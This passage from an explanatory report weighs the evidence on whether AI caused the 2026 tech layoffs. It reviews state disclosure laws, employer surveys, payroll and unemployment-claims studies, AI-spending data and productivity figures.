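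Employers can also interpret the wording in very different ways. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Read literally, "technological innovation" could have contributed to nearly any layoff at a tech company. But an employer that has to name the responsible technology will probably think of software that does its employees' work, and many layoffs that would not have happened without AI involve no such software.

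Employers also have little reason to tick the box. Ticking it gives unions, reporters and lawmakers an admission to quote, and leaving it empty leads to no further questions. The incentives are different when a company addresses investors, who may like to hear that it needs fewer people because of AI.

For these reasons, a ticked box would be much better evidence than an empty one. An employer would be very unlikely to tell the state that it had automated jobs if it hadn't. A company that blamed AI in the press but left the box empty may have been AI washing. It may also have cut jobs in anticipation of AI or to pay for data centers, and thought that neither counted as automation.

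The example of the accounting software company that lays off 20 support workers shows how much depends on the wording. The table compares New York's form with a new California law and a New York bill, setting aside the size limits. The answers are judgments based on the wording, since no court or agency seems to have settled these questions.

| Why the 20 lost their jobs | New York's checkbox | California's new notice | New York's proposed annual report |
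|---|---|---|---|
| Realized replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anticipatory cut | Unclear | Probably, if the company has chosen a system | Unclear |
| Budget shift | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Lost demand | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| AI washing | No | No | No |

Even if every employer answered honestly, these laws would probably miss most of the cuts at Oracle and Meta, where the best explanation is that money moved from staff to data centers.

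### Disclosure laws and bills

Several other governments have passed or proposed stricter rules since New York changed its form.

| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Whether technology or automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs in WARN notices are connected to AI or other technological change | In effect since October 2026 |
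| California SB 951 | Jobs replaced, the tasks involved and the type of AI | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, added and left unfilled because of AI | Passed by both houses, awaiting the governor in September 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, for a public report by the Department of Labor | Introduced in both houses of Congress |

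California's law is the most detailed that a governor has signed. It covers mass layoffs, relocations and closures caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must list how many people it is replacing, their occupations and workplaces, the tasks it will automate and the type of system it will use. It must also put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The state will publish summaries every quarter.

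The phrase "will be automated" suggests that employers can't leave out a layoff just because the software isn't running yet. But they could use the phrase "substantial part" to avoid the extra questions. An employer that attributes a third of its reasons to AI could argue that a third is not substantial, and few outsiders would know enough to disagree. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change the existing penalties or size limits. The law covers workplaces with at least 75 people, and only when they close, move 100 miles or more, or lay off 50 or more people within 30 days.

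Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date. The enacted text doesn't include one, and most California laws without one take effect on the following January 1.

Lawmakers had considered a much stronger bill. An early version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), applied to as few as 25 workers, required 90 days' notice and, at companies with more than 100 workers, gave those displaced the first chance at other jobs with the same employer. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law requires the state's employment department to write one report on AI and hiring by January 2028. California will therefore collect notices about layoffs but not about jobs that companies stop filling, where AI may have had more effect so far.

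The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require a report by March 1 each year from every company that does business in the state and either has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. Each company would estimate how many people it had displaced "due in full or in part" to its use of AI, how many it had hired for the same reason, and how many vacated positions it had decided not to fill.

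These estimates would be hard to make because a company would have to work out what it would have done without AI. Two honest companies could give very different answers about identical layoffs. The state would only have to publish totals by industry, region and company size, so outsiders might be unable to compare what an employer reported with what it told the press. A company that ignored the law would get 90 days to comply and could then owe up to $500 a day. The maximum of $182,500 a year would be a serious cost for a firm with 51 employees but trivial for Amazon.

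Both houses of the legislature approved the bill in a rush of votes at the end of their session, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that in early September lawmakers were still urging Hochul to act on it. The bill would take effect as soon as she signed it. If she signs it before March, the first reports could cover 2026, including the layoffs people argued about in the spring.

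Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill would cover federal agencies as well as companies. A national report would be more useful than separate state reports because companies like Oracle spread a single round of layoffs over many states, each with different limits and questions.

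### Epic Games and ASML

Some employers didn't blame AI even in public. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, cut more than 1,000 jobs, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, cut 1,700. RationalFX seems not to have attributed these cuts to AI either, since the part of its April total of AI-linked cuts not accounted for by other companies was too small to include all of the cuts at either one.

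Epic and ASML also had less to gain from citing AI than Block did. Epic is privately owned, so it has no public share price to lift. ASML sells the machines that chipmakers need to produce AI chips, so its investors already know that it benefits from AI. Their explanations are believable, but they don't show what companies with a stronger motive to cite AI would do.

In a survey, some hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs because it sounds better. This supports the scapegoat argument more directly than an empty box on a legal notice does, because the managers were describing their own behavior. But AI may still be part of the reason for those layoffs, so the survey doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

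### Executives who saw no effect on employment

Many of the August headlines drew on a survey in a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. More than 90% of the executives who responded reported "no impact of AI on own-firm employment over the past three years", and 89% reported no impact on labor productivity, according to Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*.

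The survey covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But the paper came out in February 2026, six months before those headlines, so its findings can't cover the spring layoffs or the productivity gains that Block and WiseTech reported later. The executives were also reporting on the previous three years, and for much of that time AI could do far less than it can now.

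The survey is good evidence that AI had not reduced employment at most companies by the start of 2026, but weaker evidence about the total number of jobs. In a hypothetical survey of 100 companies, 95 have 200 employees each and five have 20,000 each. If AI leads the five large companies to cut 10% of their staff, 10,000 people lose their jobs, yet 95% of the executives can truthfully report that AI had no effect on employment. If the small companies also cut 5% of their staff for other reasons, that adds only 950 layoffs, and AI has still caused more than 90% of the total.

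AI-attributed layoffs come from a small group of employers. CNBC found 23 companies in the S&P 500 that linked layoffs to AI, less than 5% of the index. So 90% of executives can see no effect from AI even though employers blame it for a quarter of announced cuts in some months.

An executive might also answer "no impact" if AI had replaced 20 support workers and the company had hired 20 engineers to build AI products. Total headcount wouldn't have changed, but 20 people would still have lost their jobs to AI.

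### Gartner's 80%

The executive survey is compatible with Gartner's finding that 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, whatever return they were getting from AI. Gartner studied a narrower group, companies that were piloting AI. More importantly, those companies could have cut staff for any reason. One that laid people off because of a bad year while testing a chatbot would be among Gartner's 80%, and its chief executive could correctly report that AI had no effect on employment.

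Gartner would need a comparison group to show that AI contributed to the staff cuts. If 80% of similar companies without AI pilots had also cut staff, the pilots would not explain the cuts, but if only 40% had, that would suggest that AI or the spending on it played a large part.

According to Tangermann, Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that layoffs tied to AI turn the remaining employees against it, and that their attitude is one of the strongest predictors of whether it makes a company more productive. If he is right, Gartner may have found no correlation between cuts and the return on AI because employees no longer wanted to use the software, even if it worked reasonably well.

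### Israel's official survey

The most useful survey on layoffs comes from Israel, because the researchers asked tech companies similar questions twice, in December 2025 and in June 2026. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026), conducted with the consultancy Zviran, covered about 500 businesses in the last weeks of June, including 289 high-tech companies that together employed about 130,000 people.

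Employers first described their hiring and layoffs, then chose the main reasons from a list that included AI, and finally answered direct questions about AI's effect on their plans. This order was sensible because asking the direct questions first might have led more employers to think of AI when they explained their layoffs.

In its summary, the agency reported that the share of companies planning layoffs on which AI had a "substantial" impact rose from 29% to 50%. The detailed results are less dramatic:

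| AI's effect on planned layoffs, among companies planning them | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Some effect | 29% | 33% |
| Significant effect | 0% | 17% |
| Total | 29% | 50% |

The 50% therefore includes companies where AI played only a small part. The rise from zero to 17% is still striking, but the agency doesn't say how many companies planned layoffs, so the percentages could be based on a few dozen answers.

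Companies cited AI much less often for layoffs they had already made. In June, 7% of the high-tech companies named it as a reason for broad layoffs, up from 5% in December, while 28% named efficiency measures. If about 290 companies answered each time, the rise amounts to six or seven companies and could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is a share of all the companies, including those that had made no broad layoffs. Since 28% gave efficiency as a reason for broad layoffs, at least that many had made them, so at most a quarter of the companies with broad layoffs named AI. That is close to the December forecast, when 29% of employers planning layoffs expected AI to have some effect. If employers' June plans prove equally accurate, AI will play some part at about half of the companies making broad layoffs in the second half of 2026, and a significant part at one in six.

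The change in hiring was clearer. The share of companies that had hired fewer people because of AI rose from 3% to nearly 10%, or from about nine companies to 28 if the samples were of similar size. In December only 5% had planned to do so, though the agency warns that it worded the two questions differently. (The summary describes the 10% as companies that recruited new employees because of AI, which is the opposite of the detailed result and presumably a mistake.)

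A company can leave a job unfilled without paying severance, filing a WARN notice or attracting press coverage, so it makes sense that AI would affect hiring sooner than layoffs. A count of layoffs would miss the effect on hiring even if every employer gave its true reason for cutting jobs.

The survey also includes signs of other causes. Software companies laid off 6.6% of their staff in the first half of the year, compared with 1.1% at hardware companies. The agency links this gap to AI, which puts software companies under more competitive pressure while raising demand for chips. Companies with 50 to 200 employees had the highest layoff rate, 8.7%, which the agency also links to exchange rates and rising employment costs in Israel. On average, the surveyed companies hired the equivalent of 8% of their workforce, laid off 2.8% and lost another 4.3% to resignations, so they were still growing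 slightly.

### How the surveys fit together

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from who answered and what they answered about.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Executives in four countries | Companies in many industries | No effect of AI on employment in the past three years | Over 90% |
| Gartner | Companies piloting AI | Workforce reduced for any reason | 80% |
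| Israel, past layoffs | High-tech companies | AI named as a reason for broad layoffs | 7% |
| Israel, past hiring | High-tech companies | Hired less because of AI | 10% |
| Israel, planned layoffs | High-tech companies planning layoffs | AI has some or a significant effect on the plans | 50% |

The two surveys that measured AI's past effect had similar results. In one, 7% of Israeli tech companies named AI as a reason for layoffs. The other 93% is close to the share of executives elsewhere who saw no effect on employment. Both surveys covered a period when few companies had cut jobs because of AI, which may be why the results don't show the bigger effect one would expect in tech.

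The 50% figure stands out because it covers plans, and only at companies that had already decided on layoffs. It also comes from a direct question about AI, and an employer who wouldn't list AI among the main reasons for a layoff may still agree that it had some effect.

The surveys weaken the claim that AI had already replaced large numbers of workers by early 2026. They count less against the idea that AI caused a good part of the tech layoffs, because a few very large companies made most of those cuts and would barely change a percentage of companies. Surveys also easily miss budget shifts. A finance chief who cuts staff to pay for data centers might report that AI had no effect on employment, because they attribute the cuts to the spending.

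### Rehiring after AI-attributed cuts

If companies cut jobs because they expected too much of AI, some will probably have to hire people again. Klarna, which had to start spending on human support staff again, is still the clearest example. IBM's increase in entry-level hiring is a weaker one, because the company may not have been refilling the jobs it had automated.

There is little evidence beyond such cases. Lists of layoffs don't record hiring, so they can't confirm the prediction by RationalFX and TradingPlatforms that many of the jobs would reappear abroad at lower pay. An American support worker's job might move to India under another title, with an outside contractor as the employer.

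In the Israeli survey, most companies that planned layoffs also planned to hire. The Israel Innovation Authority suggests that some may be replacing experienced employees with people who are used to working with AI. If so, these companies need as many people as before and are letting employees go for lacking a skill. Such layoffs would be neither a failed attempt at automation nor a case of AI doing the work of the people who left.

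California's notices may eventually make rehiring easier to study, because employers will have to list the occupations and tasks they are automating. If a company reports that software will replace 60 support workers in Sacramento, then advertises 40 similar jobs there six months later, anyone can compare the two. The dropped provision would have helped even more by requiring companies to offer such openings first to the people they had just laid off.

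## What employment data show about jobs lost to AI

Employers in the Israeli survey reported a clearer effect of AI on hiring than on past layoffs, and American payroll records suggest the same pattern. Those records are also the best evidence for the argument, made in the spring, that AI had begun to displace workers.

Jack Dorsey of Block and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, are two of the most visible people linking AI to job losses, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, cite his warning as an example of the worries they set out to test. The warning was a forecast, so the layoffs of early 2026 could neither confirm nor refute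 it. Anthropic also benefits when people believe its product can do office work. The claim that young office workers are already losing out rests mainly on research at Stanford.

### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used anonymous records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time. They scored each occupation for AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, and sorted them into five groups by score. Software developers are in the most exposed group and cleaners are in the least exposed.

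They found that from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

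The "kept pace" figure measures AI's effect correctly only if young people in both sets of occupations would have fared equally well without AI, which nobody can observe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Researchers suspect AI mostly because of the age pattern. If companies simply needed less software, experienced developers should have lost jobs too. But among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two groups most exposed to AI grew by about 10%. One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at what they learn from years of practice. New graduates have mostly the first kind of knowledge.

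Data on how people use AI fit this explanation. Anthropic publishes figures on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or get its help while doing the tasks themselves. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly get help.

The payroll records show no sign of mass unemployment, and Amodei's forecast is still a long way from coming true. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations, so the missing jobs come to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

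The number of young workers in an occupation can fall because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring explains the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both groups, and by at least as much in the most exposed. If employers were laying them off because of AI, one would expect the opposite. The rate combines layoffs with resignations, so a larger fall in resignations could hide a small rise in layoffs, but a wave of layoffs among young workers is unlikely.

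### What survives when other causes are taken into account

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. For these checks they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, again for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
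|---|---:|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. So neither the correction of pandemic overhiring in tech nor the 2022 tax change, which hit software companies hardest, can be the main explanation. But because the gap would exist without tech companies, it is not really evidence about them.

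Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. The gap falls from 18 points to 9 after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and chance could explain the remainder. Employers may have wanted fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge people gain through formal education, it would reduce employment in occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also found that even among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, those more exposed to AI did worse, which a weak market for graduates doesn't explain.

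The gap is probably smaller in the economy as a whole. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources almost agree on professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration. The gap therefore seems real in office industries, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to every young American in an exposed job.

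In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledged that their comparisons of workers within the same firm depend more on the choice of method than they did before the team improved its data. The results still point in the same direction.

### The decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues argue that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began rising too early for AI to be the cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits in each state. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations, such as programming, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's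 release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

Data from more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles show similar timing. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the jobs most exposed to AI, and this gap appeared before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market had weakened for graduates generally.

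Frank and colleagues also used millions of course syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with the most such coursework found jobs slightly faster. They should have had the hardest time if AI had made their skills worthless. However, students who choose these courses may differ in other ways.

They warn about confounding, in which two possible causes change at the same time and a researcher credits one with the effect of the other. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, tech companies were starting to undo their pandemic hiring, and the tax change took effect that year. A researcher who treats November 2022 as the moment AI arrived will attribute the effects of all these changes to AI. In Frank and colleagues' own data, AI exposure seemed to raise the risk of unemployment considerably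 after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

This demonstration shows that the AI effect is uncertain, but not that it is zero. Interest rates had already risen when ChatGPT came out, and they stayed well above their pandemic level afterward. The periods after ChatGPT's release and after the rate increase are therefore almost the same, so a statistical model can easily attribute an effect of AI to interest rates. The Stanford check on interest rates may not capture how higher rates affected office work, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods.

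Unemployment claims also miss much of what the Stanford team measured. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits, so a fall in entry-level hiring would barely show up in the claims data. Claims capture layoffs better, but the data end in October 2025, the month Amazon announced its first large round and well before the cuts at Block, Atlassian, Oracle and Meta.

Frank and colleagues note exceptions to their national result in California, Washington and Alaska, where the risk of unemployment for computer and mathematical workers rose after ChatGPT's release. Timing alone therefore can't rule out a contribution from AI in those states. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another study of unemployment claims in California, which found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. Layoffs due to AI would probably appear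 first in California and Washington, where many of the largest tech companies have their headquarters, but tech companies also did much of their pandemic hiring there.

### How the two sides answer each other

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed up to mid-2020, because office work suffered less in the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 only undid the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. A correction should have stopped there, but they lost another 17 points and were still losing ground after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. In an earlier reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar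 and Chen (2026) argued that interest rates were a poor explanation for such a disproportionate decline in entry-level hiring.

Frank and colleagues responded in October that the Stanford gap widened gradually instead of opening suddenly in November 2022, which fits a decline that had already begun. They also pointed out that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, as it would if employers wanted fewer graduates of every kind. They cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York researchers who found that job postings for exposed occupations started falling before ChatGPT and fell at similar rates for junior and senior roles.

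A general slowdown in hiring could also produce much of the age pattern. A hiring freeze, whatever its cause, mainly hurts people looking for their first job, because most people who already have jobs keep them. Exposed occupations often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on employers hiring people that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

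Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler linked the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and found that AI exposure explained much less of the fall once they took remote work into account. Schindler still said that "AI may well still matter for junior hiring", according to the University of Warwick's *remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings instead.

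The dating argument is strong evidence against the claim that AI started the decline in 2022, but much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, because by then AI could do far more than the original ChatGPT. Any effect of AI should have grown as AI improved, and the Stanford numbers support the AI explanation only weakly on this point. The gap reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025 and widened by about four more points in the next 11 months, so it grew no faster than before, although AI was improving more quickly. This doesn't refute the AI explanation, because companies need time to adopt new tools, but a sudden mass replacement of workers would have widened the gap faster. The evidence suggests that other causes started the decline and that AI has probably contributed to it since, though nobody has managed to measure by how much.

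### Companies that bought AI and kept hiring

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether any particular employer uses it. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, tried to get around this by looking at what companies spend. They studied 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, a service for company cards and bill payments, and linked their payments to AI companies with employment histories that Revelio Labs collects from online profiles. (Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs is also one of the authors of the study of unemployment claims, so the two are not fully independent.)

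The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and ranked adopters by AI spending per employee. The top third increased their headcount by about 10% over the following two years, compared with similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12%, and they also employed more people in customer service and engineering. The other two thirds showed no significant change.

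This fits poorly with the idea that heavy use of AI quickly leads to fewer jobs. It also seems to support Sam Altman, who told CNBC that the companies adopting AI the most were hiring the most. But growing firms may also buy more AI because they are growing. Suppose a start-up with 27 employees raises $10 million from investors, then hires five people and buys them the latest coding tools in the same quarter. Its AI spending and headcount rise together because the investors' money paid for both.

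The firms in the study look a lot like that start-up. Before adopting AI, the typical high-intensity adopter was growing by 8.9% a year, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted it. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the others. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared early adopters with later ones, which is much fairer but doesn't remove the bias if firms tend to buy AI just before they expand. In three of the 11 months the researchers checked before adoption, the headcounts of the high-intensity adopters and their comparison group already differed significantly. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such month on average.

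High-intensity adopters also spent little on AI compared with the cost of added staff, which makes it hard to believe that AI caused all the growth. They averaged 27 employees and spent about $34 a month per employee on AI, or roughly $11,000 a year in total. Ten percent more staff is nearly three people, costing about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. AI could have brought in enough business to pay for them, but it seems more likely that many of these firms were going to hire anyway.

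Their size also makes them a poor guide to the spring's layoffs. A firm of 27 people has few surplus staff to cut, no data centers to pay for, and plenty of room to grow. But the study may help explain the Stanford result. ADP's sample leans toward larger employers, so if young people are increasingly finding work at small new firms, their employment could fall more in ADP's data than in the economy as a whole.

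The consultancy PwC found that headcount was growing faster at companies that use AI heavily, but that entry-level workers made up a shrinking share of their hires, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

Yu and colleagues used annual reports to judge how far large American companies had adopted AI. By 2025, 21% of S&P 500 companies were using it in production or had built it deeply into their business, up from 5% in 2022. Among technology companies, those with more employees had adopted AI further. Large companies can spread the cost of an AI system over more work, which could explain this pattern even if AI were already shrinking its heaviest users. The researchers make no claim about cause and effect.

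The clearest case of AI replacing workers comes from freelancing. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) also used Ramp's payment records and found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers later cut that spending and bought more AI. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. Some of these firms may have needed less work done, but a price difference that large would give a company good reason to try AI first. Freelancers are not on a company's payroll, so neither a layoff count nor the ADP data would include them.

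### The productivity test

Oxford Economics, the consultancy that suspected in January that companies were using AI as cover for routine cuts, proposed checking productivity growth. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour of work should grow faster, because companies would produce the same amount with fewer people.

Productivity growth was not speeding up in the year when employers blamed AI for more layoffs than ever. Output per hour at American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That is above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but at the low end of the range for the past two years.

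The productivity test can detect only very large effects, though. American employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls, and the 142,393 announced job cuts they attributed to AI from January to November are less than 0.1% of that number. Even if AI had taken over all those jobs without any loss of output, productivity would have risen by less than a tenth of a percent, too little to notice in a figure that changes by much more from one quarter to the next. To add a full percentage point to productivity growth in one year, AI would have to do the work of about 1.6 million people. The figures are evidence against replacement on that scale, but they provide almost no information about the 80,000 tech jobs.

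Productivity data also can't distinguish between most of the meanings of "because of AI". If a company cuts staff to pay for data centers, or because it hopes that next year's AI will do the work, there is no reason to expect productivity to rise yet. Looking for a rise in productivity therefore tests only whether AI has already replaced workers, and can't rule out that AI led to layoffs in these other ways.

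Yu and colleagues compared individual companies, which avoids the problem of scale, and found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, although companies that used AI in production had higher profit margins. Their data end in 2025, so they would not include the faster software development that Block and WiseTech reported in 2026. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure, as Oracle's data-center revenue showed.

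### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the retraining nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The other 800,000 missing jobs are those that white-collar employers would have added since April 2023 if the earlier trend had continued.

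The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", which agrees with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. They suggested AI as a cause but said higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the projected trend. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that trend, so the shortfall is only about 4.5%. If something other than AI, such as an aging population, slowed growth by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019, it would account for nearly half of the missing jobs. The decline of 700,000 doesn't depend on a projection, since it compares two actual numbers, but it begins in 2023, when many companies still had more office staff than they needed.

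The institute and RAISE US also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share had hardly changed. This comparison is more useful for judging AI's role, because a general slowdown should have affected postings everywhere, but the difference is modest.

RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to AI, so it has a reason to present the problem as serious. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), and some of those might prefer a less alarming account.

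Even losses on this scale would be hard to see in the productivity figures. If AI were doing the work of all 1.5 million missing workers, it would have raised output per hour by about 0.9% since April 2023, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year.

### Why layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect

The accounting software company with 100 customer support workers could lose 20 jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose 25 of the workers leave every year for other jobs, and the company normally hires 25 replacements. Once its AI assistant resolves a fifth of all questions, the company hires only five, and a year later the team has 80 people. AI has eliminated as many jobs as 20 layoffs would have, but layoff trackers have nothing to record, and the 20 people the company would have hired are looking for work elsewhere, unaware that they missed out on these jobs.

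Companies with high turnover can shrink quickly this way. If AI were responsible for just one in seven of the 1.5 million missing jobs, that would about equal all the layoffs employers have attributed to AI since Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking them in 2023. A low layoff count is therefore weak evidence that AI has had little effect.

A high count can overstate the jobs lost to AI, because it includes AI washing and because trackers don't subtract the people a company hires to replace those it laid off. Layoff counts also swing widely from month to month, as Challenger's AI count did between May and October, while the Stanford gap in young people's employment widened steadily through June.

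The employment data can't show whether AI caused the tech layoffs, although some commentators cited the data's stability to argue that it could not have. RationalFX counted 59,510 job cuts by American tech companies in the first quarter, some of them abroad, which is at most about one in every 2,700 American jobs. National employment and productivity figures would have looked almost the same whether AI had caused all of those layoffs or none of them. The payroll study can't show this either, because the gap it found comes mostly from hiring rather than layoffs.

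Measuring AI's effect on hiring would require employers to report the jobs they chose not to fill. A bill New York's legislature passed this year would ask them to estimate that number, but a manager who never advertised a job may not remember whether AI was the reason.
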